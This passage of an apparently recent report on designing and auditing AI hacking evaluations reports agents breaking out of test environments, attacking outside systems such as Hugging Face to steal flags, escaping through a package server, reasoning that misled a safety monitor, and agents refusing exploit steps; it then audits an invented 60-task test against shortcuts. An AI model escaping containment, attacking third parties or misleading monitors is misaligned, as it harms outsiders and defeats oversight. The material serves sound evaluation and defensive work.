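"Invalid" has to be a separate result from "failed", because the agent might pass a clean rerun of the test. The evaluator also has to record what the agent does in failed runs. The real target that Opus 4.7 attacked was not part of the exercise, so the attack presumably produced no flag. A grader that checked only for the flag would have recorded all four runs as ordinary failures.

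Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs by the intended route and 10 by stealing the flag from an outside system. It fails the other 40, and in 5 of those it also attacks an outside system. The usual pass rate is 60%. Discarding the 10 runs with stolen flags gives 50 out of 90, or 56%, and removes most of the attacks from the record. An evaluator who reports solved tasks and attacks separately would say that the agent solved 50% of the tasks, and might solve up to 60% if those 10 runs were repeated, and that it attacked outside systems in 15% of runs.

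The second figure measures what the agent did under particular conditions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier rate. A low rate is not evidence that a model can't carry out such an attack, because the model may be able to but not try.

Anthropic's follow-up tests show how to study a model's willingness to attack separately from its skill. Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack and made the hacking easy, so that skill would not decide the result. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs (interval about 26% to 52%). That interval suggests about 50 runs. If each ordinary model also had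 about 50 runs, its attack rate in similar runs could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Why cases do not give a rate

One well-documented case in July 2026 was enough to prove that agents can break out of a test to cheat on it. But the measured frequency depends heavily on which runs are counted.

Anthropic first found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found seven runs in total, or one in 69 million. The events are almost the same, but the second rate is about 3,000 times lower because the search covered so many records in which a break-in was unlikely. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, by contrast, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

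The OpenAI figures also don't come from independent agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, but they were reading the same messages and copying one another, so this is closer to one event than to hundreds. Cheating rates on hacking challenges at least come from separate runs.

Companies also find only the cases that they look for or that someone reports. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved. Anthropic's first search missed the January case. If another developer hasn't reported a case, that is therefore weak evidence that its models have done nothing similar.

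### With or without the internet

Cutting off internet access keeps the model from looking up published solutions and protects outsiders, but it also removes the documentation and tools that a real attacker would use. A low score on an offline test supports only the claim that the model can do little without those resources.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's open-access tests. Limiting a model's connection can also fail to contain it, as happened at OpenAI when a model got out of its test environment through a server for downloading packages.

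One compromise is to test the narrow claim offline and the broader one with saved copies of useful websites, with the solutions removed. OpenAI now limits high-risk tests that need web material to a cached service of roughly this kind. An agent can read a saved page but can't create an account on it. Mythos 5 had to register an email address and then a PyPI account before it could publish its package, so a test with saved pages would have missed that behaviour.

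Simulated websites would let an agent take such steps without harming anyone, but the agent may realise they are simulated. In Anthropic's version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what those results imply for real systems.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all ExploitGym runs on 20 July, shut down the research model and removed the package server from its testing environment. It is adding several independent barriers between its tests and the internet. It has also extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, an alarm helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had traced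 suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them with a monitor that can block an action and end the run. It now asks outside testers to keep tests offline by default, verify the isolation before each test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision beforehand. Prompts have to state what the agent may attack, and should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that is told it has no internet access when it does has reason to think that everything it finds online is part of the simulation.

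Testers also have to confirm that each task can be solved as intended, because agents often look for another route when it can't. This check makes the test more accurate as well as more secure, whereas the other changes mostly contain the agent and leave the grader as it was. Better isolation would not have stopped ExploitGym's agents from calculating their flags once they knew how the test generated them, but random flags would have.

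A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the old transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

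## Designing and auditing one test from start to finish

The test in this section and all its results are invented. It has 60 tasks, and its designers want it to show that an agent can find unknown flaws in unfamiliar software. They found one flaw in each of 60 little-known open-source programs and reported the flaws privately to the programs' maintainers, so nobody had published them when the designers built the test.

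Several official documents cover parts of this work. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, draws on the NIST draft. It doesn't cover how to build a test, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agent tests. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what AISI requires of tests that outside developers submit to it. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own.

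### Writing the claim and listing the ways round it

The designers claim that, given the source code of a program it has not seen before, the agent can find an unpublished flaw by analysing the code and write a working exploit for it. Claiming only that the agent "can find unknown flaws" would be too loose, because a script that fires standard attacks at every program will occasionally hit a flaw that nobody knew about.

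The agent gets the code, a runnable copy of the program, a command line, a server for downloading software packages, and one submission. The designers set the threshold ε at 5%, so an agent without the skill should pass at most one task in twenty.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to say what a test leaves out. The invented test leaves out attacks on whole networks, defended systems and known flaws. NAAIMES also recommends measuring the parts of a skill separately, and Black and colleagues recommend testing one capability at a time. The invented test does neither, because an agent that finds a flaw but can't exploit it fails. The designers accept this because a program can check an exploit much more reliably than a written description of a flaw.

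They then list the ways to pass without the skill:

| Route to a pass | Countermeasure or check |
|---|---|
| Remembering the program from training | Withhold the flawed part of the program and see whether the agent still passes |
| Looking up a published repair | Block the open internet and read the traces |
| Trying standard attacks | Run a script that knows only standard attacks |
| Guessing the flag | Generate a new random flag for every run |
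| Crashing or flooding the program | Require the same attack to fail on a repaired copy |
| Fooling the grader | Put the grader on a separate machine, then attack it |

They also check that no file the agent can open contains a flag or solution. CAISI learned to do this after agents found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

The designers copy CAISI's current practice for network access. CAISI runs coding tests fully offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install packages and visit a few approved sites, because it had seen agents use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

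### Building the pairs and separating the grader

Each task has a flawed copy of the program and a repaired one. The agent sees only the flawed copy and submits an attack program, which may send at most 50 requests. The grader starts both copies with fresh flags on a machine the agent can't reach, then runs the attack against each. The agent passes if the attack obtains the flag from the flawed copy but not from the repaired one.

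If an attack works on both copies, a person reviews it, since it may be a generic trick or a second genuine flaw. AISI's standard would not allow this review, because it requires fully automatic scoring.

A stricter form of pairing would give the agent each copy in a separate run, which would also show whether the agent reports flaws in sound code. But this would double the number of runs, and the claim doesn't cover false alarms.

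The designers also need tasks for adjusting the agent's instructions. NAAIMES recommends keeping these separate from the tasks used for the final result, and suggests setting aside 70% to 80% of all tasks for adjustment. That would leave only 12 to 18 of the 60 tasks for the result, far too few to support a 5% threshold. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so the designers build 15 extra tasks for adjustment and keep all 60 for the result.

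### Running the checks

The agent passes 30 of the 60 tasks. A do-nothing agent, which submits an empty program, passes none. A script that tries the same 20 standard attacks on every program, without reading any code, passes five. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar check for tests of safety guards, the filters that judge agents' behaviour. The check is whether a "deliberately capability-poor rule" can predict the right answers.

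For the removal test, the designers withhold the module that contains the flaw, both as source code and as a program to run. The agent still gets the documentation and the rest of the code. It passes nine tasks, including the five that the script passed. All nine are among its original 30.

The designers also run two controls. In the first, they withhold a module of similar size that has nothing to do with the flaw, and the agent passes 27 tasks. In the second, which *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* calls a repeat-original control, they run the original test again unchanged. The agent passes 29 tasks, failing four that it passed before and passing three that it failed. The fall from 30 to 27 is small enough to be chance, but the fall to 9 when the flawed module is withheld is too large for that. The agent passes 18 fewer tasks without the flawed module than without the unrelated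 one, which suggests that about 18 of its original passes depended on seeing the flawed module.

These checks are expensive. METR recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. If an expert needs six hours at $100 an hour, that budget is $1,200 a run. The original test, its repetition and the two removals come to 240 runs, or up to $288,000.

Next, the designers hire someone to attack the test and let them read the grader's code. The attacker passes all 60 tasks because submitted programs run on the same machine as the two copies and can read the flags from its disk. A program that took both flags would fail the pair check, but the grader always starts the flawed copy first, so the attacker's program takes only the first flag.

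The designers move submissions to a machine that can reach the copies only over a network, and they start the copies in random order. A new attack then fails on every task, while the designers' own 60 exploits still work. The agent had not used the trick in any of its 30 passes. AISI's standard requires designers to test any custom scoring code but not to attack it, whereas Wang and colleagues' checklist includes attacks before release.

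### Reading the traces and testing people

Two people read the traces of all 30 passes. In 6 of the 21 tasks that the agent had passed only when the flawed module was available, it had downloaded a newer version of the program from the package server and compared it with the version in the task. The maintainers had already published their fixes, so the comparison revealed the flaw. Allowing package installation, as CAISI does, lets an agent do this unless the evaluator also limits which versions the server offers.

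The removal test had missed these six because the shortcut also depended on the flawed module. Without the old code, the agent had nothing to compare the new version with. An agent can therefore fail a removal test even when the task has a working shortcut.

With only 30 passes, people can read every trace. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. On a larger test, a model would have to do most of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the model's labels against human labels on traces not used to write its instructions.

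METR's protocol focuses on runs that fell short of full marks. Someone reads each one to check whether the task, the scoring or the software was to blame. The designers also read their agent's 30 failures and find that it refused to write an exploit in two of them. Those two failures are not evidence that the agent lacks the skill. Dubois and colleagues describe the same problem on Cybench, where some agents declined key steps as "too dangerous".

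Finally, security researchers who have not seen the solutions attempt the tasks with the agent's resources. One person solves 54 tasks and a second solves the other six, so every task is possible. The 66 attempts take about 400 hours and cost roughly $40,000. AISI's standard requires only evidence that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample, or one in each category. Completing one sample would show that the set-up works, but the other 59 tasks could still be broken.

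It would be better to try the tasks on experts before any agent runs, although this account describes that step last. Expert trials can reveal that a task is impossible. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it, and the model it was testing ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. Trials can also reveal that a task is too easy. Black and colleagues point out that experts often have tools that make a task much simpler than its designers expect.

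### Between 15 and 24 supported solves

The six passes that used a published repair don't support the claim. The nine tasks that the agent also passed without the flawed module are harder to judge. In the original runs, the agent opened that module every time before writing its exploit. It may have found the flaw by reading the code, or it may have used an attack it would have tried anyway.

In five of the removal runs, the agent used a standard attack. In the other four, it reconstructed the missing module from memory and found the flaw there. That takes skill, but the agent was already familiar with the program, so these passes don't support the claim as written.

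If the agent solved all nine as intended in the original runs, it has 30 − 6 = 24 supported solves. If it solved none of them as intended, it has 30 − 6 − 9 = 15. The test's headline score is 50%, but the supported score is only between 25% and 40%.

METR (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks that the model completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. Its estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate was very uncertain (13 to 11,400 hours) because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

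The choice matters less in the invented test. If only the six looked-up passes are in question, counting them as failures gives a score of 40%, discarding them gives 44% and counting them as successes gives 50%. CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules when they are rare and failing them automatically when they are common. The designers instead record the six as invalid and plan to rerun those tasks with the newer versions blocked, because the agent may be able to solve them honestly.

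### Why the nine tasks need rebuilding either way

The nine tasks need repair whether or not this agent used shortcuts on them. An agent without the skill could pass all nine with standard attacks or from memory, which is 15% of the 60 tasks and three times the threshold. If this agent solved them honestly, its score of 24 is right, but the next agent might pass the same tasks with shortcuts, and nobody could tell the difference from the scores alone. If this agent did use shortcuts, its own score is also wrong.

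Although deleting all nine tasks would take less work, the designers change the five that standard attacks can solve so that the exploit needs a value that appears only in the flawed module. These five involve common kinds of flaw, and a test without them would cover less of what real software contains. The designers replace the other four with programs written for the test, which no model can have memorized. For all 60 tasks, they also restrict the package server to versions from before the repairs.

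Changing a test after seeing the results is risky. METR warns that developers may be under pressure to build new tests that produce the result they want. The designers can reduce this risk by writing down, before they run any agents, which results will lead them to repair the test, and by having an outsider approve the changes.

On the revised test, the agent passes 25 tasks, and the traces show no shortcuts. This is more than the 24 it could have been credited with before, because it can find some of the flaws it had previously looked up. The rebuilt tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the drop from 30 to 25 does not precisely measure score inflation. With the flawed modules withheld, the agent passes no tasks.

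### What no passes in 60 runs can prove

If the agent passes a proportion p of tasks without the key evidence, and the results are independent, the chance of no passes in 60 runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A true pass rate of 4.9% would produce a clean result one time in twenty, so the runs can't rule it out. They do rule out much higher rates, and this upper limit of 4.9% just meets the designers' threshold of 5%. A single pass would have raised the limit to about 7.7%. Deleting the nine tasks would have left 51, and a clean result on those would have given a limit of 5.7%. Meeting a threshold of 1% would take 299 clean runs.

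The designers have to repeat the removal runs on all 60 tasks, not only the nine they rebuilt. They left the other 51 alone because the agent had failed them without the key evidence, so those failures are weak evidence of how often a shortcut works. They also can't keep repeating the whole set until the agent passes no tasks. If the true pass rate without the key evidence is 5%, one set of 60 has a 4.6% chance of producing no passes, but five sets give a 21% chance that at least one will. METR's protocol allows repeated rounds until the confidence interval falls below the threshold, provided the evaluator corrects for stopping early.

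The calculation also assumes that one task's result tells nothing about another's. Suppose that the designers had instead taken five flaws from each of 12 programs. If an agent remembers one of these programs, it may pass all five of its tasks. A common approximation for the number of independent tasks is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group go together, from 0 to 1:

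| Results within a program (ρ) | Equivalent independent tasks | Upper limit after no passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (0) | 60 | 4.9% |
| Moderately related (0.25) | 30 | 9.5% |
| Always the same (1) | 12 | 22% |

If every removal run fails, the designers can't tell from those runs which row applies, because there is no variation from which to estimate ρ. They would have to assume a value or use an estimate from the ordinary runs.

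Running the same task several times creates a similar problem. Five runs of each of the 60 tasks would make 300 runs, but they would not be independent, because a shortcut that is missing from a task will be missing all five times. Treating them as independent would lower the limit to about 1%. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites Miller's finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that uncertainty can be more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for repeated sampling of the same item. Tripling the error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent results.

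How much repetition helps depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs can make both estimates more precise, but the second also depends on which questions the designers chose. The invented claim is about unfamiliar software in general, so it needs the second estimate. For that estimate, the agent's 25 passes give a solve rate of 42%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 55%.

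The number of attempts also has to match, because extra tries give a shortcut more chances to work. If an evaluator later lets agents submit ten times, the removal runs must allow ten submissions. This is easy to overlook. The Cybench set-up that Dubois and colleagues describe put no limit on submissions.

### A one-page report

The designers can put the main results on a single page:

| Item | First version | Revised version |
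|---|---|---|
| Claim | Finds an unpublished flaw in an unseen program by analysing its code, and exploits it | Same |
| Not covered | Networks, defended systems, known flaws, false alarms | Same |
| Resources | Code, local copy, command line, package server, $1,200 per run, one submission | Same, with package versions restricted |
| Threshold ε | 5% | 5% |
| Tasks passed | 30 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Passes traced to a published answer | 6 | 0 |
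| Do-nothing agent | 0 | 0 |
| Script of standard attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Flawed module withheld | 9 | 0 (upper limit 4.9%, if tasks are independent) |
| Unrelated module withheld | 27 | 24 |
| Attack with the grader's code visible | 60 before repair, 0 after | 0 |
| Failures that were refusals | 2 | 1 |
| Tasks solved by people | 60 | 60, including the rebuilt ones |
| Supported solves | 15 to 24 | 25 |
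| Main gap | Nine tasks with a shortcut | Only one agent tried |

The page should also give the exact versions of the model, the scaffold and the test, and the location of the logs. NAAIMES recommends keeping the full logs of both the tested model and any model that graded it, with the settings for each run. It also recommends that evaluators report signs that a model recognised the test.

Some fields have fuller standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 things, in six categories, that a developer should report about a chemical or biological test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers already share many details of their tests with some outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

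A developer will be most tempted to leave out the row for the main gap. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) sets a good example by applying the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to its own test and naming the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

A complete page still does not meet every official requirement. According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The invented audit deals mainly with internal validity and, if the designers publish enough detail, reproducibility. The page includes no measure of external validity, which concerns performance outside the test.

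### When to audit again

A test needs a new audit when it is used on a stronger model, even if the test hasn't changed. NIST (2025) warns that cheating may become a bigger problem if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat. The clean removal runs apply to only one agent, and a newer model may remember more programs or guess more flaws from the documentation. The designers should repeat the removal runs and the attack with the new model, and read its passing traces.

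The designers tested the threshold for a particular set of resources R. A web search tool, a larger budget or extra submissions would change R and could give agents a new way to pass without the capability. The designers need to repeat only the checks that the change could affect. If they add a search tool, for example, they would rerun the removal test and look for published answers in the traces, but the repaired copies would still be sound.

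Solutions will be published, since the maintainers repair the flaws and anyone can write about them. The designers can check regularly for new releases and security notices about the 60 programs, and replace a task when its flaw becomes public. AISI requires test developers to include a canary string, a fixed sequence of characters that helps reveal whether a model's training data contained the test, though it can't prevent a leak. NIST goes further in its AITE programme by keeping the test data private and running the models in its own closed environment.

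The designers should also check any change to the tasks or the grader. Even a small correction to the grader can introduce a new loophole, so they should attack the grader again after every change to it. NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that readers can tell a redesign from a small correction.

A new use of the score can also require a new audit. CAISI observes that claims about AI systems often don't match what the benchmark measured. If a company cites the 25 solves as evidence that the agent could break into a defended network, the designers would have to start again from that claim, because they never tested it.
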